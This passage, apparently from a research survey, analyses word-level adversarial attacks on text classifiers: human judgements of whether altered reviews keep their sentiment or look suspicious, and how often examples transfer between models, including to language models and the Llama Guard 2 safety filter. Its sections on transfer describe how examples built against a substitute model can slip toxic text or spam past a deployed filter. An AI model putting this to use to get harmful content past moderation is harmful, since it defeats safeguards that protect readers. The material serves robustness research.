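This affects the 60% figure, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately spread their sample over texts with up to 40% of their words changed. In the first part of the study, 149 of the 192 readings for TextFooler were of texts with more than 20% of their words changed. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT, it changed an average of 16.7% of the words in short film reviews. FGA and IGA cap their changes at 20%, which may be one reason readers found FGA the least suspicious attack. A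 sample that matched the attacks' usual output would probably have raised less suspicion overall.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report odd results for grammar. In their analysis, readers were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammatical errors, and they saw fewer errors in texts with more changes. When readers saw only the adversarial texts, BERT-ATTACK had the fewest errors (23.7%) and CLARE the most (53.8%), but when they also saw the originals, BERT-ATTACK had the most (55.4%) and CLARE the fewest (16.4%). The answers were probably coded backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, correcting the mistake removes all of these oddities, and readers were in fact more likely to suspect ungrammatical texts.

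English proficiency made little difference to how participants labelled altered texts. Those with limited working English gave the expected label 72.4% of the time, those with professional English 72.6%, and native or bilingual speakers 70.7%. The professional group flagged 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for the limited group. They may also have flagged more unaltered texts, so this doesn't show that they were better at spotting alterations. Native speakers were the most likely to notice added grammatical errors, at 45.0% compared with 31.7% for the limited group.

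### Short reviews and long ones

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, had already found that some attacks succeed by changing the sentiment of the text. They compared six attacks using automatic measures. Three of the attacks shift the word embeddings and then replace each one with the nearest real word, which mostly produced word salad. A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English still rated some of it as very acceptable. Xu and colleagues showed readers only texts from the other three attacks: TextFooler, HotFlip with whole-word swaps, and TYC, a 2019 attack that also works through embeddings but swaps words one at a time.

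The texts were Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, and the attacks targeted a recurrent network classifier. Readers saw 50 texts from each attack, half of them originally positive and half negative. The table gives the results at the setting where the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to roughly 75%.

| Texts | Natural to read | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
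| Originals | 72% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 74% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 48% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 28% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

The "can't tell" option helps separate texts whose meaning was reversed from texts that were muddled. Readers' extra errors on TextFooler's texts were nearly all reversals, and those texts read as naturally as the originals. TYC produced both reversed and muddled texts. Readers called 74% of TextFooler's texts good paraphrases, but they called 81% of HotFlip's and 91% of TYC's bad ones.

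HotFlip did worse on sentiment when it could change only one word, with 44% of its texts keeping their sentiment and 40% reversing it. In a short restaurant review, the single swap that changes the classifier's answer often replaces a word like "awesome". Xu and colleagues say that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment. TextFooler's 69% has a margin of error of about 13 points because each attack was tested on only 50 texts, but even the top of that range is below the 85.9% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. The "can't tell" option probably accounts for part of the difference, because readers who had to choose would have guessed right about half the time.

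Readers are more likely to see the original sentiment in an adversarial text when the text is longer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier for IMDB reviews, which average a couple of hundred words, and had several people rate the sentiment of each result. Among the texts that fooled the classifier, 93% of TextFooler's and 82% of BAE's kept their sentiment, compared with 55.4% of BAE's in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. BAE had changed only about 4% of the words, so readers had plenty of other evidence of what the reviewer thought. Averaging several ratings also removes some of the readers' own mistakes.

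In one review, the writer calls a film "one of the dullest movies" they have ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which nearly reverses the sentence's meaning, but readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score because the writer spends the rest of it complaining that big stars agreed to take part.

### When people choose the words

Mozes and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people could write better adversarial examples than the algorithms. Morris and colleagues had shown that strict filters remove most synonym attacks, which could mean either that valid word swaps are rare or that the algorithms are bad at finding them.

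Forty-three crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier by replacing single words in 170 reviews, without adding or deleting any. The interface highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's prediction and showed how its confidence changed after each replacement. The workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could change words freely, but 48.8% of the time when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in the field did worse still.

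A separate group of readers then judged the results. Only 58% of the workers' successful texts kept their sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's, so the workers produced a successful text that kept its sentiment for about 28% of the reviews. Most comparisons of naturalness found no significant difference between the workers' texts and the algorithms'. The workers needed an average of 10.9 attempts for each successful text that kept its sentiment, while TextFooler needed 515 and PSO about 141,000.

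This doesn't show that valid swaps are rare, because people who have to think of every change themselves can't search widely, and the task already took them nearly two hours on average. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews, and most of its texts kept their label. But its success doesn't show that its swaps preserved the meaning, as the "neatest" example illustrates.

Texts that fooled the classifier were less likely to keep their original sentiment than texts that did not. Among texts edited by workers, 58% of the successful ones kept it, against 90% of the failed ones. The figures were 82% and 97% for BAE, and 86% and 98% for GeneticAttack. Selecting texts that change a classifier's answer therefore also tends to select texts whose correct answer has changed. As a result, an attack's edits may rarely change the correct answer in a random sample, even though many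 of its successful examples are invalid.

Recent attacks on short texts have the same weakness, at least when a language model judges the texts. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. The best attack in the paper's comparison scored 66.2% for label consistency and 38.0% for fluency.

### Degrees of suspicion

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected about 3,700 ratings of single-sentence film reviews through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Raters used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unlike a yes-or-no question, the scale let them distinguish a typo that anybody could have made from a sentence that no person would write.

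| Texts | Mean suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Typos (an attack by Pruthi and colleagues) | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |
| All altered texts | 2.42 |

The differences between adversarial texts and the originals are small, and for GeneticAttack and TextFooler they fell just short of statistical significance. Readers also often disagreed with each other. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43.

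Readers suspected 27% of the altered texts if only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues prefer the looser cut-off because its result is closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found earlier. But under that cut-off readers also suspected 61% of the originals, far more than Dyrmishi and colleagues' 21%. The gap between altered and original texts is 10 points with either cut-off, compared with 39 points in the earlier study.

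The heavily altered texts in that study probably explain some of the difference. Its participants also answered questions about grammar and clarity just before deciding whether a text was altered, which may have made them read more closely. The two studies rank TextFooler and BAE in opposite orders, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why.

Readers' expectations slightly affect how suspicious they are. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told readers that most of the sentences were altered. Mean suspicion rose to 2.42 for originals and 2.64 for altered texts, so the warning made readers more suspicious of both but no better at telling them apart.

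Scores that compare an altered text with its original barely correlate with how suspicious readers find the altered text. The correlation was −0.057 for BLEU and −0.138 for the best of the 11 scores tested, which makes sense because the readers never saw the originals. To predict suspicion directly, Tonni and colleagues trained a model on the readers' ratings, and its predictions correlated with readers' judgments at 0.515. They then made TextFooler reject candidates that the model scored as too suspicious, and readers preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs. Tonni and colleagues had picked these 23 texts because TextFooler's first version looked bad and the model predicted that it could be improved, so the gain on typical texts would be smaller.

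### Comparing the two versions

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers showed readers altered texts together with their originals, with the changed words highlighted, and asked them to rate how close the two versions were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average for TextFooler was 2.94 on 603 film reviews and 2.82 on 1,800 customer reviews from Trustpilot. Only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of the customer reviews scored 1. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported.

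Changed names hurt readers' ratings the most. In one review, cables imported "from the us and china" became yarn imported "from the us and porcelain". The 100 customer reviews with a changed name averaged 3.12. Wrong word forms (2.84) and foreign words (2.78) made no significant difference. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so other factors account for most of what bothers readers.

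Tonni and colleagues then blocked these three kinds of change and repeated the attack on the 449 customer reviews that readers had rated worst. New readers gave 247 of them a better score, and the overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54. The new average overstates the benefit, because it uses the new version only where it scored better and the old one everywhere else. Ratings also vary so much between people that texts picked for their bad scores would tend to score better when rated again, even if unchanged.

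### Whether it matters that readers notice

Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial text has to escape notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people can't easily detect the change, and relies on automatic measures because human checks are slow and expensive. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject the requirement. Someone who wants to get an insult past a content filter needs the target to understand it, but it doesn't matter whether the target notices the strange spelling.

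Dyrmishi et al. and Tonni et al. reply with cases in which the attacker must deceive a reader as well as a model. A phishing email must get past the spam filter and then persuade somebody to click, and people are usually advised to spot such emails by their clumsy language. A fake review is worthless if customers can tell that a program wrote it. Dyrmishi et al. also cite a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack inserted names such as "Donald Hobo", which no reader would take seriously.

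Both sides are right about their own cases, so imperceptibility can't be part of the definition of an adversarial example. The conditions an adversarial text must meet depend on its purpose.

| Use | What has to hold | What can give way |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | Readers understand the abuse | Spelling, grammar and suspicion |
| Phishing, fake reviews, fake news | The message survives and readers don't suspect it | Closeness to the original wording |
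| Hiding a writer's gender from a classifier | The text still says what the writer meant | Some suspicion, if readers don't mind an edited text |
| Testing or training a classifier | The correct label is unchanged | Fluency, if the classifier will also meet clumsy text |

The published suspicion rates are at best a rough guide to how often people would suspect a phishing email or fake review. Participants in these studies knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, while people reading email usually get no such warning. But email readers can also check the sender and the link, and studies of isolated sentences don't measure the effect of those checks.

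For testing a classifier or measuring transfer, what matters most is whether a text keeps its original label, and the right measure is how much more often readers mislabel the adversarial texts than the originals. The label also matters for training. Zhang and colleagues accept misspelled words and broken syntax only when the aim is to make a model more robust, and even then they require the correct answer to stay the same. Xu and colleagues warn that reviews with flipped sentiment may be useless for training because they don't expose any weakness in the classifier.

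## How far examples transfer between text classifiers

A spammer usually can't send thousands of trial messages through someone else's spam filter, but they can train a similar filter, find messages that get past it, and send those. This works only if adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made against one model also fool another.

### Measuring transfer

Researchers attack a source model, keep the altered texts that fool it, and give those texts to a target model that played no part in the attack. With $s$ for the source and $t$ for the target, the transfer rate is

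$$T(s \to t) = \frac{\text{number of texts that fool both } s \text{ and } t}{\text{number of texts that fool } s}$$

A text counts as fooling the target if the target gives it any label other than the original one.

The transfer rate counts only the inputs on which the attack succeeded against the source model. If an attack succeeds on 80% of inputs and 25% of the resulting examples transfer, the target model misclassifies examples from only 20% of the inputs. Some papers report the transfer rate, which is 25% here, and others report the 20%.

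### TextFooler's transfer table

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they reported how accurately each target classified the examples made against each source. Subtracting their figures from 100% gives transfer rates. For IMDB film reviews, they used BERT and two older kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM):

| Source (IMDB) | Target: CNN | Target: LSTM | Target: BERT |
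|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | 25.1% | – | 12.1% |
| BERT | 15.9% | 14.9% | – |

The CNN's accuracy on examples made against the LSTM is 74.9%, so about a quarter of them transfer. When TextFooler could query the CNN directly, it cut the CNN's accuracy to zero.

For the SNLI sentence pairs, the other two models were InferSent and ESIM, both designed for comparing sentences:

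| Source (SNLI) | Target: InferSent | Target: ESIM | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | – | 37.3% | 32.3% |
| ESIM | 50.6% | – | 40.7% |
| BERT | 41.8% | 45.4% | – |

Jin and colleagues conclude that examples made against a more accurate model transfer better, and that BERT's therefore transfer best. Their results only partly support this. A fair comparison tests examples from two source models on the same target, and BERT is a source in four such comparisons. Its examples transfer clearly better in one, where ESIM is the target, and clearly worse in two, against the LSTM's on IMDB and ESIM's on SNLI. The fourth comparison is about even (14.9% against 15.1%). The broader claim about accuracy is better supported when BERT is the target, since examples from the more accurate of the other two models transfer better on both datasets.

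Some of these "transfers" are also mistakes that the target would have made on the unaltered text. BERT misclassified 9.8% of the CNN's examples, but it also misclassified 9.1% of the unaltered reviews in the main experiment. The true transfer rate is therefore much less than 9.8%. It is probably a little more than the difference of 0.7 points, because the examples all come from reviews that the CNN classified correctly, and BERT probably misclassifies fewer of those than average even when they are unaltered.

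Jin and colleagues found higher transfer on SNLI, a sentence-pair task, than on IMDB reviews. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite pattern for PDBS, an attack that uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words. On Yelp reviews, 43% to 48% of its examples transferred between BERT and an LSTM, compared with 27% to 35% between BERT and ESIM on the MNLI sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as consistent with Jin and colleagues'. The two studies used different attacks and datasets, so neither result is good evidence about how the type of task affects transfer.

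### An experiment with 63 models

BERT and an LSTM differ in many ways, and a table of this kind can't show which differences matter. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 60 models by combining three kinds of network (CNNs, LSTMs and LSTMs that read in both directions) with different depths and inputs, and added BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

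They studied four factors:

- Tokenization is how the model splits up text. Some models read whole words, some read single characters, and some use both.
- Architecture is the kind of network.
- Embeddings are the vectors that a word-based model starts from, either random or taken from one of three ready-made tables (GloVe, word2vec and fastText).
- Capacity is the number of layers, from one to six.

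Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG News stories and 1,000 short film reviews with two methods, PWWS and GeneticAttack. For each source model, they took 500 examples that had fooled it and tried them on the other models. They studied four factors (architecture, depth, tokenization and embeddings) by varying one and holding the other three fixed. For example, to test the effect of architecture on transfer to a two-layer, word-based LSTM, they generated the examples on a CNN with the same depth, tokenization and embeddings.

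They also needed to allow for the fact that some targets are easier to fool than others, whatever the source. They therefore trained each target twice with identical settings but different random starting values, made examples against one copy and tried them on the other. This gives the target's base rate, roughly the transfer to expect when the source differs from the target only by chance. The effect of a factor is then the shortfall from the base rate:

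$$\text{shortfall} = T(t' \to t) - T(s \to t)$$

where $t'$ is the second copy of the target.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has a base rate of 60%. Examples made against a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. C is a better stand-in for B than for A, even though its examples fool A more often, because their success rate is 10 points below B's base rate and 20 points below A's.

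The average shortfalls were:

| Factor varied | AG News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | AG News, GeneticAttack | Film reviews, GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Embeddings | 0.085 | 0.114 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Capacity | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in every column. With PWWS, using a source that tokenizes text differently from the target lowers transfer by nearly 29 percentage points on AG News, while using one with a different number of layers lowers it by fewer than 7. With GeneticAttack, even a difference in tokenization lowers transfer by only 3 to 5 points, and the effects of embeddings and capacity differ by 0.2 points on AG News. An attacker who used GeneticAttack would gain little from choosing the source carefully. Yuan and colleagues ran this attack without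 its usual language-model filter, which would have removed about 65% of the candidate words, so its examples may read less naturally than usual.

The order also depends on how widely each factor varied. Going from words to characters is about the largest possible change in tokenization, but going from one layer to six is a small change in capacity by current standards. The experiment shows that depth matters little among small networks, but it can't show that size matters little in general.

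The same study found that transfer also depended on tokenization. On AG News with PWWS, examples made against word-based models with random embeddings fooled similar models 45.7% of the time but character-based models only 21.4% of the time. Among word-based models, the choice of embeddings made little difference. Examples made against GloVe models fooled random-embedding models 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against random-embedding models did.

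### Transfer in the two directions

Transfer from one model to another can differ from transfer in the reverse direction. These are Yuan and colleagues' average rates for AG News with PWWS, where "BERT" includes RoBERTa and ALBERT:

| Source | Target: LSTM | Target: two-way LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
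| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Examples made against BERT models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but examples made against LSTMs fooled BERT models only 19.0% of the time. Most of this asymmetry remains after allowing for how easy each target is to fool, using the transfer rates within each family as rough base rates. Those rates were 39.6% for BERT and 44.8% for LSTMs. Transfer from LSTMs to BERT was about 21 points below the BERT rate, while transfer from BERT to LSTMs was about 9 points below the LSTM rate.

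Three other experiments measured transfer in both directions between the same pair of models. One, reported in *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used BERT-ATTACK on IMDB reviews.

| Attack and dataset | BERT to LSTM | LSTM to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS, AG News | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| PDBS, Yelp | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK, IMDB | 19.4% | 14.6% |

The gap always runs the same way, but in every experiment except Yuan and colleagues' it is only 3 to 5 points. Ordinary errors account for part of it, since LSTMs tend to be slightly less accurate. Transfer varies more between attacks and datasets than between the two directions.

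### How invalid examples inflate the rate

None of these rates separates valid examples from texts whose correct label has changed. The calculations below are inferences from the definition of transfer. Their numbers are invented except where they refer to a study.

Suppose an attack alters 100 positive reviews so that the source model labels them all negative, but the changes make 20 of them actually negative. A target model that made no mistakes would label only those 20 negative, and the experiment would still record a 20% transfer rate.

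More generally, let $v$ be the share of examples whose correct label has changed, $\tau$ the rate at which the valid examples fool the target, and $a$ the target's accuracy on the invalid ones. For a task with two labels, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-v)\,\tau + v\,a$$

If $v$ is 20%, $\tau$ is 10% and $a$ is 90%, the measured rate is 26%, and 18 of those 26 points come from invalid examples. Improving the target's accuracy on the invalid examples would raise the measured rate and make the target look less robust.

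The effect can be large for the attacks that readers judged most harshly. Readers' labels suggested that sentiment had reversed in about 43% of BAE's and CLARE's short reviews. If it had, a perfect classifier would show a transfer rate of 43%, well above every figure in TextFooler's IMDB table. The effect is smaller for TextFooler but still matters. Human judges gave 15% of the SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT a different label from the original. If the target model labelled most of those pairs as the judges did, they would account for up to about 13 of the 42 to 45 percentage points of transfer from BERT. The true contribution is smaller because the judges made some mistakes.

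*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) raises the same concern about translation systems. An altered sentence may need a different translation, so comparing the output with the original sentence's translation can exaggerate an attack's success.

Selecting examples that fool many models increases the share that are invalid. Suppose that 10% of the examples that fool a source model are invalid, that 90% of the invalid ones also count as fooling a second model, and that 20% of the valid ones fool it. Of every 100 examples, 9 invalid and 18 valid ones transfer, so a third of the transferred examples are invalid. If a third model has the same rates, about 69% of the examples that transfer to both models are invalid. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so more of the valid examples would transfer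 than in this calculation, but the invalid share would still tend to grow. An example that fools every model is therefore worth checking by hand before treating it as a shared weakness.

Yuan and colleagues derived replacement rules from their models and used them to alter news stories. They print three altered stories that all 63 models misclassified. One refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush", and another says that lawmakers wanted to "contract" NASA's budget instead of cutting it. The wording is odd, but the topics haven't changed, so these are genuine errors. Bad synonyms usually don't change a story's topic, so the AG News results are more trustworthy than those for short film reviews.

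Subtracting a base rate also helps. If two sets of examples contain the same share of invalid texts, and the target is equally accurate on both, the term $v\,a$ cancels and leaves

$$m_{t' \to t} - m_{s \to t} = (1-v)\,(\tau_{t' \to t} - \tau_{s \to t})$$

Invalid examples then make the shortfall look smaller, but they don't create one. If a fifth of the examples were invalid, a true shortfall of 25 points would appear as 20. Yuan and colleagues' ranking of factors is therefore more reliable than their raw transfer rates.

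### How weak targets distort the rate

An inaccurate classifier can also seem unusually vulnerable. For example, two targets might be 95% and 75% accurate and never change their answers when an attacker alters a text. If the examples are a fair sample of the data, the simple calculation, which counts every wrong answer as a transfer, still gives them transfer rates of 5% and 25%.

This probably affects the MNLI results of Liu and colleagues. BERT misclassified 27.4% of the examples made against ESIM, but it also misclassified 15.7% of the unaltered test pairs. More than half of the apparent transfer could therefore be errors BERT would have made anyway, though the true share is probably lower because the examples were made from pairs that ESIM had classified correctly.

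The remedy is to count only texts that the target classified correctly before the attack. Even then, a prediction made with low confidence may change after any rewording. Comparing the adversarial examples with synonym swaps chosen without using a model would show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

### Large language models as classifiers

The *TF-Attack* experiment included three large language models alongside the older networks. Each row gives the success rate, in percent, of BERT-ATTACK examples made against one source model. Where the source and target are the same model, the figure is for a direct attack.

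| Source | CNN | LSTM | BERT | LLaMA | Baichuan | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.7 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LSTM | 22.9 | 94.1 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| BERT | 19.8 | 19.4 | 91.0 | 8.7 | 19.6 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA | 21.7 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 86.1 | 27.2 | 16.2 |
| Baichuan | 21.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 89.3 | 14.8 |

Direct attacks succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, while transferred examples succeeded only 9% to 27%. LLaMA's examples transferred better than BERT's to all four targets the two models have in common. LLaMA was also a difficult target, and its examples fooled the small networks more often than theirs fooled it. For example, 22.0% of LLaMA's examples fooled the LSTM, but only 9.5% of the LSTM's fooled LLaMA. Yuan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for BERT.

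Baichuan, another large language model, doesn't fit this pattern. The small networks' examples fooled it about as often as its examples fooled them. A large model can therefore be easy to fool, though part of the difference might come from Baichuan misclassifying more film reviews even when they are unaltered.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested whether adversarial examples made against BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers also fool Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Their attack uses gradients to shift the text's embeddings, then picks the nearest real tokens. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, 8% to 15% of the examples transferred. The same attack run directly against Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80.5% of the time.

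The transfer rate varied with the type of text, which matters to anyone running a filter. Among the toxic texts, 31% to 42% transferred, so examples made against a much smaller model still got a good deal of hateful text past the larger one.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga counted an example as transferring only if Llama Guard 2 had classified the original correctly. This keeps the target's ordinary mistakes from counting as transfer, but it understates the transfer rate if the total still includes originals that the target got wrong. From the paper's definition, the rates appear to be shares of all the examples that fooled the source. If so, the reported 8% to 15% would be roughly 12% to 22% of the texts that could have transferred, because Llama Guard 2 was only 69.2% accurate on ToxiGen.

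The problem is more serious on Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments, where the reported transfer was 1.8% to 3.1%. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the unaltered toxic comments, because its safety categories don't cover ordinary rudeness. An attack can't get a comment past a filter that was already letting it through, so the low transfer figure is not a sign of robustness.

At the other extreme, *From Insight to Exploit* reports transfer rates of 68% to 100%. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B each rewrote spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims until the same model misclassified them. The researchers then tested the rewritten texts on separate classifiers, and all of the hate-speech examples transferred.

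Changed labels probably explain a good part of this. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were less aggressive, and that placeholders had often replaced the links, phone numbers and email addresses in spam. A mild comment may no longer be toxic, so a target classifier that labels it non-toxic may be right. The paper doesn't give the share of examples affected, but the formula above allows a rough estimate. If valid examples fooled the target 20% of the time and it classified 90% of the invalid ones correctly, a measured rate of 68% would require about 69% of the examples to be invalid. Changed labels alone could produce the higher rates only if nearly every example were invalid, so some of the transfer may well be real.

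*Q-FAKER* comes closer to the spammer's position, because it never queries the target and gets one attempt per text. Its source model is GPT-2 with a small classification layer trained on different data for the same task. The attack keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest, steering it towards words that raise the source model's error. Its success rate was 0.7% and 5.1% on two spam datasets, but 43.3% and 54.6% on two datasets for detecting sensitive information. These are shares of all attempted inputs, so they aren't strictly transfer rates.

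The difference between the tasks may again come from changed labels. Half of a spam message is often enough to show that it is spam. But if GPT-2 replaced the half containing the sensitive detail, the new text may contain nothing sensitive, and the target's changed answer would be correct. TextFooler, limited to ten queries per text, succeeded on none of the inputs in these four datasets, so an attacker might still prefer to work from a substitute model.

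These experiments can't show whether Yuan and colleagues' order of factors holds for large language models, because BERT and Llama Guard 2 differ in tokenization, architecture, number of layers (12 and 32), training data and definition of harmful text. The *TF-Attack* results weakly suggest that similarity between models still helps. LLaMA was the best source for attacking Baichuan, and Baichuan for attacking LLaMA, but each beat the next-best source by less than four points. A proper test of the order would need versions of one large model that differ only in tokenizer or only in size, and people to check the labels of the examples that transfer.

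## Why examples made for one classifier fool another

If a word swap made for one classifier also fools another, the two models must have something in common. They may have learned from the same data, split text in the same way, or represent it similarly. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| What the models share | How it would cause transfer | What it predicts |
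|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same accidental links between words and labels | Counting words and labels is enough to find swaps that fool many models, and transfer falls when the training data contain different accidents |
| Tokenization | Both register the same change when a word changes | Transfer is highest between models that split text in the same way, whatever data they learned from |
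| Representations | Both place a text in a similar position relative to their decision boundaries, the dividing lines between labels | Transfer rises with shared pretraining or architecture, even when data and tokenization stay fixed |

### The fragile-features hypothesis

The best-known version of the data explanation comes from image research. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses them along with visible features such as ears and tails. Two classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one model reverses it for the other.

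Write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any number computed from the input, scaled to average zero. A feature is useful but fragile if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the changes that the attacker is allowed to make. The feature agrees with the label on ordinary inputs, and the attacker can make it disagree.

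To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should do no better than chance, which is 10%. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

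To test whether these features explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the original model's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained model of that architecture. But fragile features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built examples that don't transfer and found that a classifier can't learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) considers models that learn without labels and disputes how general the features are.

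In text, a word that happens to occur mostly with one label is a natural candidate for a fragile feature, since swapping it for a synonym removes it. The closest use of the hypothesis on text is a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which trained classifiers to discard fragile features and keep robust ones. Robustness improved a lot on two sets of film reviews and on AG News, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because a defence can work for other reasons. Discarding the fragile features should also have lowered accuracy somewhat if they had been adding much beyond the robust ones. There doesn't appear to be a published relabelling experiment on text.

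### Replacement rules

The main evidence on text comes from the replacement rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from their models. Each rule pairs a label with a word swap, such as "in a positive review, replace 'brilliant' with 'brainy'". The substitutes are WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech as the original word.

To score the rules, Yuan and colleagues took six models and averaged their logits, the raw scores that a model gives each label before it turns them into probabilities. They then tried every allowed swap in every training text. Write $g(x;z)$ for the average logit for label $z$, and $\hat{x}$ for the text after the swap $w \to \hat{w}$. The score of a rule for texts with label $y$ is

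$$h(y, w \to \hat{w}) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{x}\Big[g(x;y) - g(\hat{x};y) + \sum_{z \neq y}\big(g(\hat{x};z) - g(x;z)\big)\Big]$$

where $c$ is the number of times the swap was tried on texts with that label. Suppose that in one positive review a swap lowers the positive logit from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises the negative one from −1.0 to −0.4. That review contributes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the rule's score is the average over all such reviews.

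An attacker with the finished list doesn't need to query the target. Given a text and its label, the attacker makes the highest-scoring swap, then the next, until 30% of the words have changed.

Yuan and colleagues also built a second list without using any model. It relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

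$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that the word says nothing about the label. The score of a swap is the loss of PMI with the correct label plus the gain with the other labels:

$$h(z, w \to \hat{w}) = \mathrm{PMI}(w,z) - \mathrm{PMI}(\hat{w},z) + \sum_{z' \neq z}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(\hat{w},z') - \mathrm{PMI}(w,z')\big]$$

Half of the film reviews are positive. The published values imply that about 81% of the occurrences of "brilliant" are in positive reviews, so its PMI with "positive" is $\log_2(0.807/0.5) = 0.69$ and its PMI with "negative" is $\log_2(0.193/0.5) = -1.37$. "Brainy" occurs only in negative reviews, so its PMI with "negative" is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ and its PMI with "positive" would be minus infinity.

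The paper's table avoids the infinity by printing 0 for a pair that never occurs, and it appears to add about 5.48 to every other value. On that scale, "brilliant" scores 6.168 with "positive" and 4.109 with "negative", while "brainy" scores 0 and 6.478. The swap scores (6.168 − 0) + (6.478 − 4.109) = 8.54. Most of that score comes from the arbitrary 0, so a swap scores highly whenever the new word has never appeared with the correct label.

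Such a link can arise by chance. In the same reviews, "toilet" occurs only in negative ones and "bathroom" only in positive ones. Neither word describes the quality of a film, and each may have occurred only once or twice. A word that occurs once always has the highest possible PMI with the label of the review it appears in.

### How well the rules work

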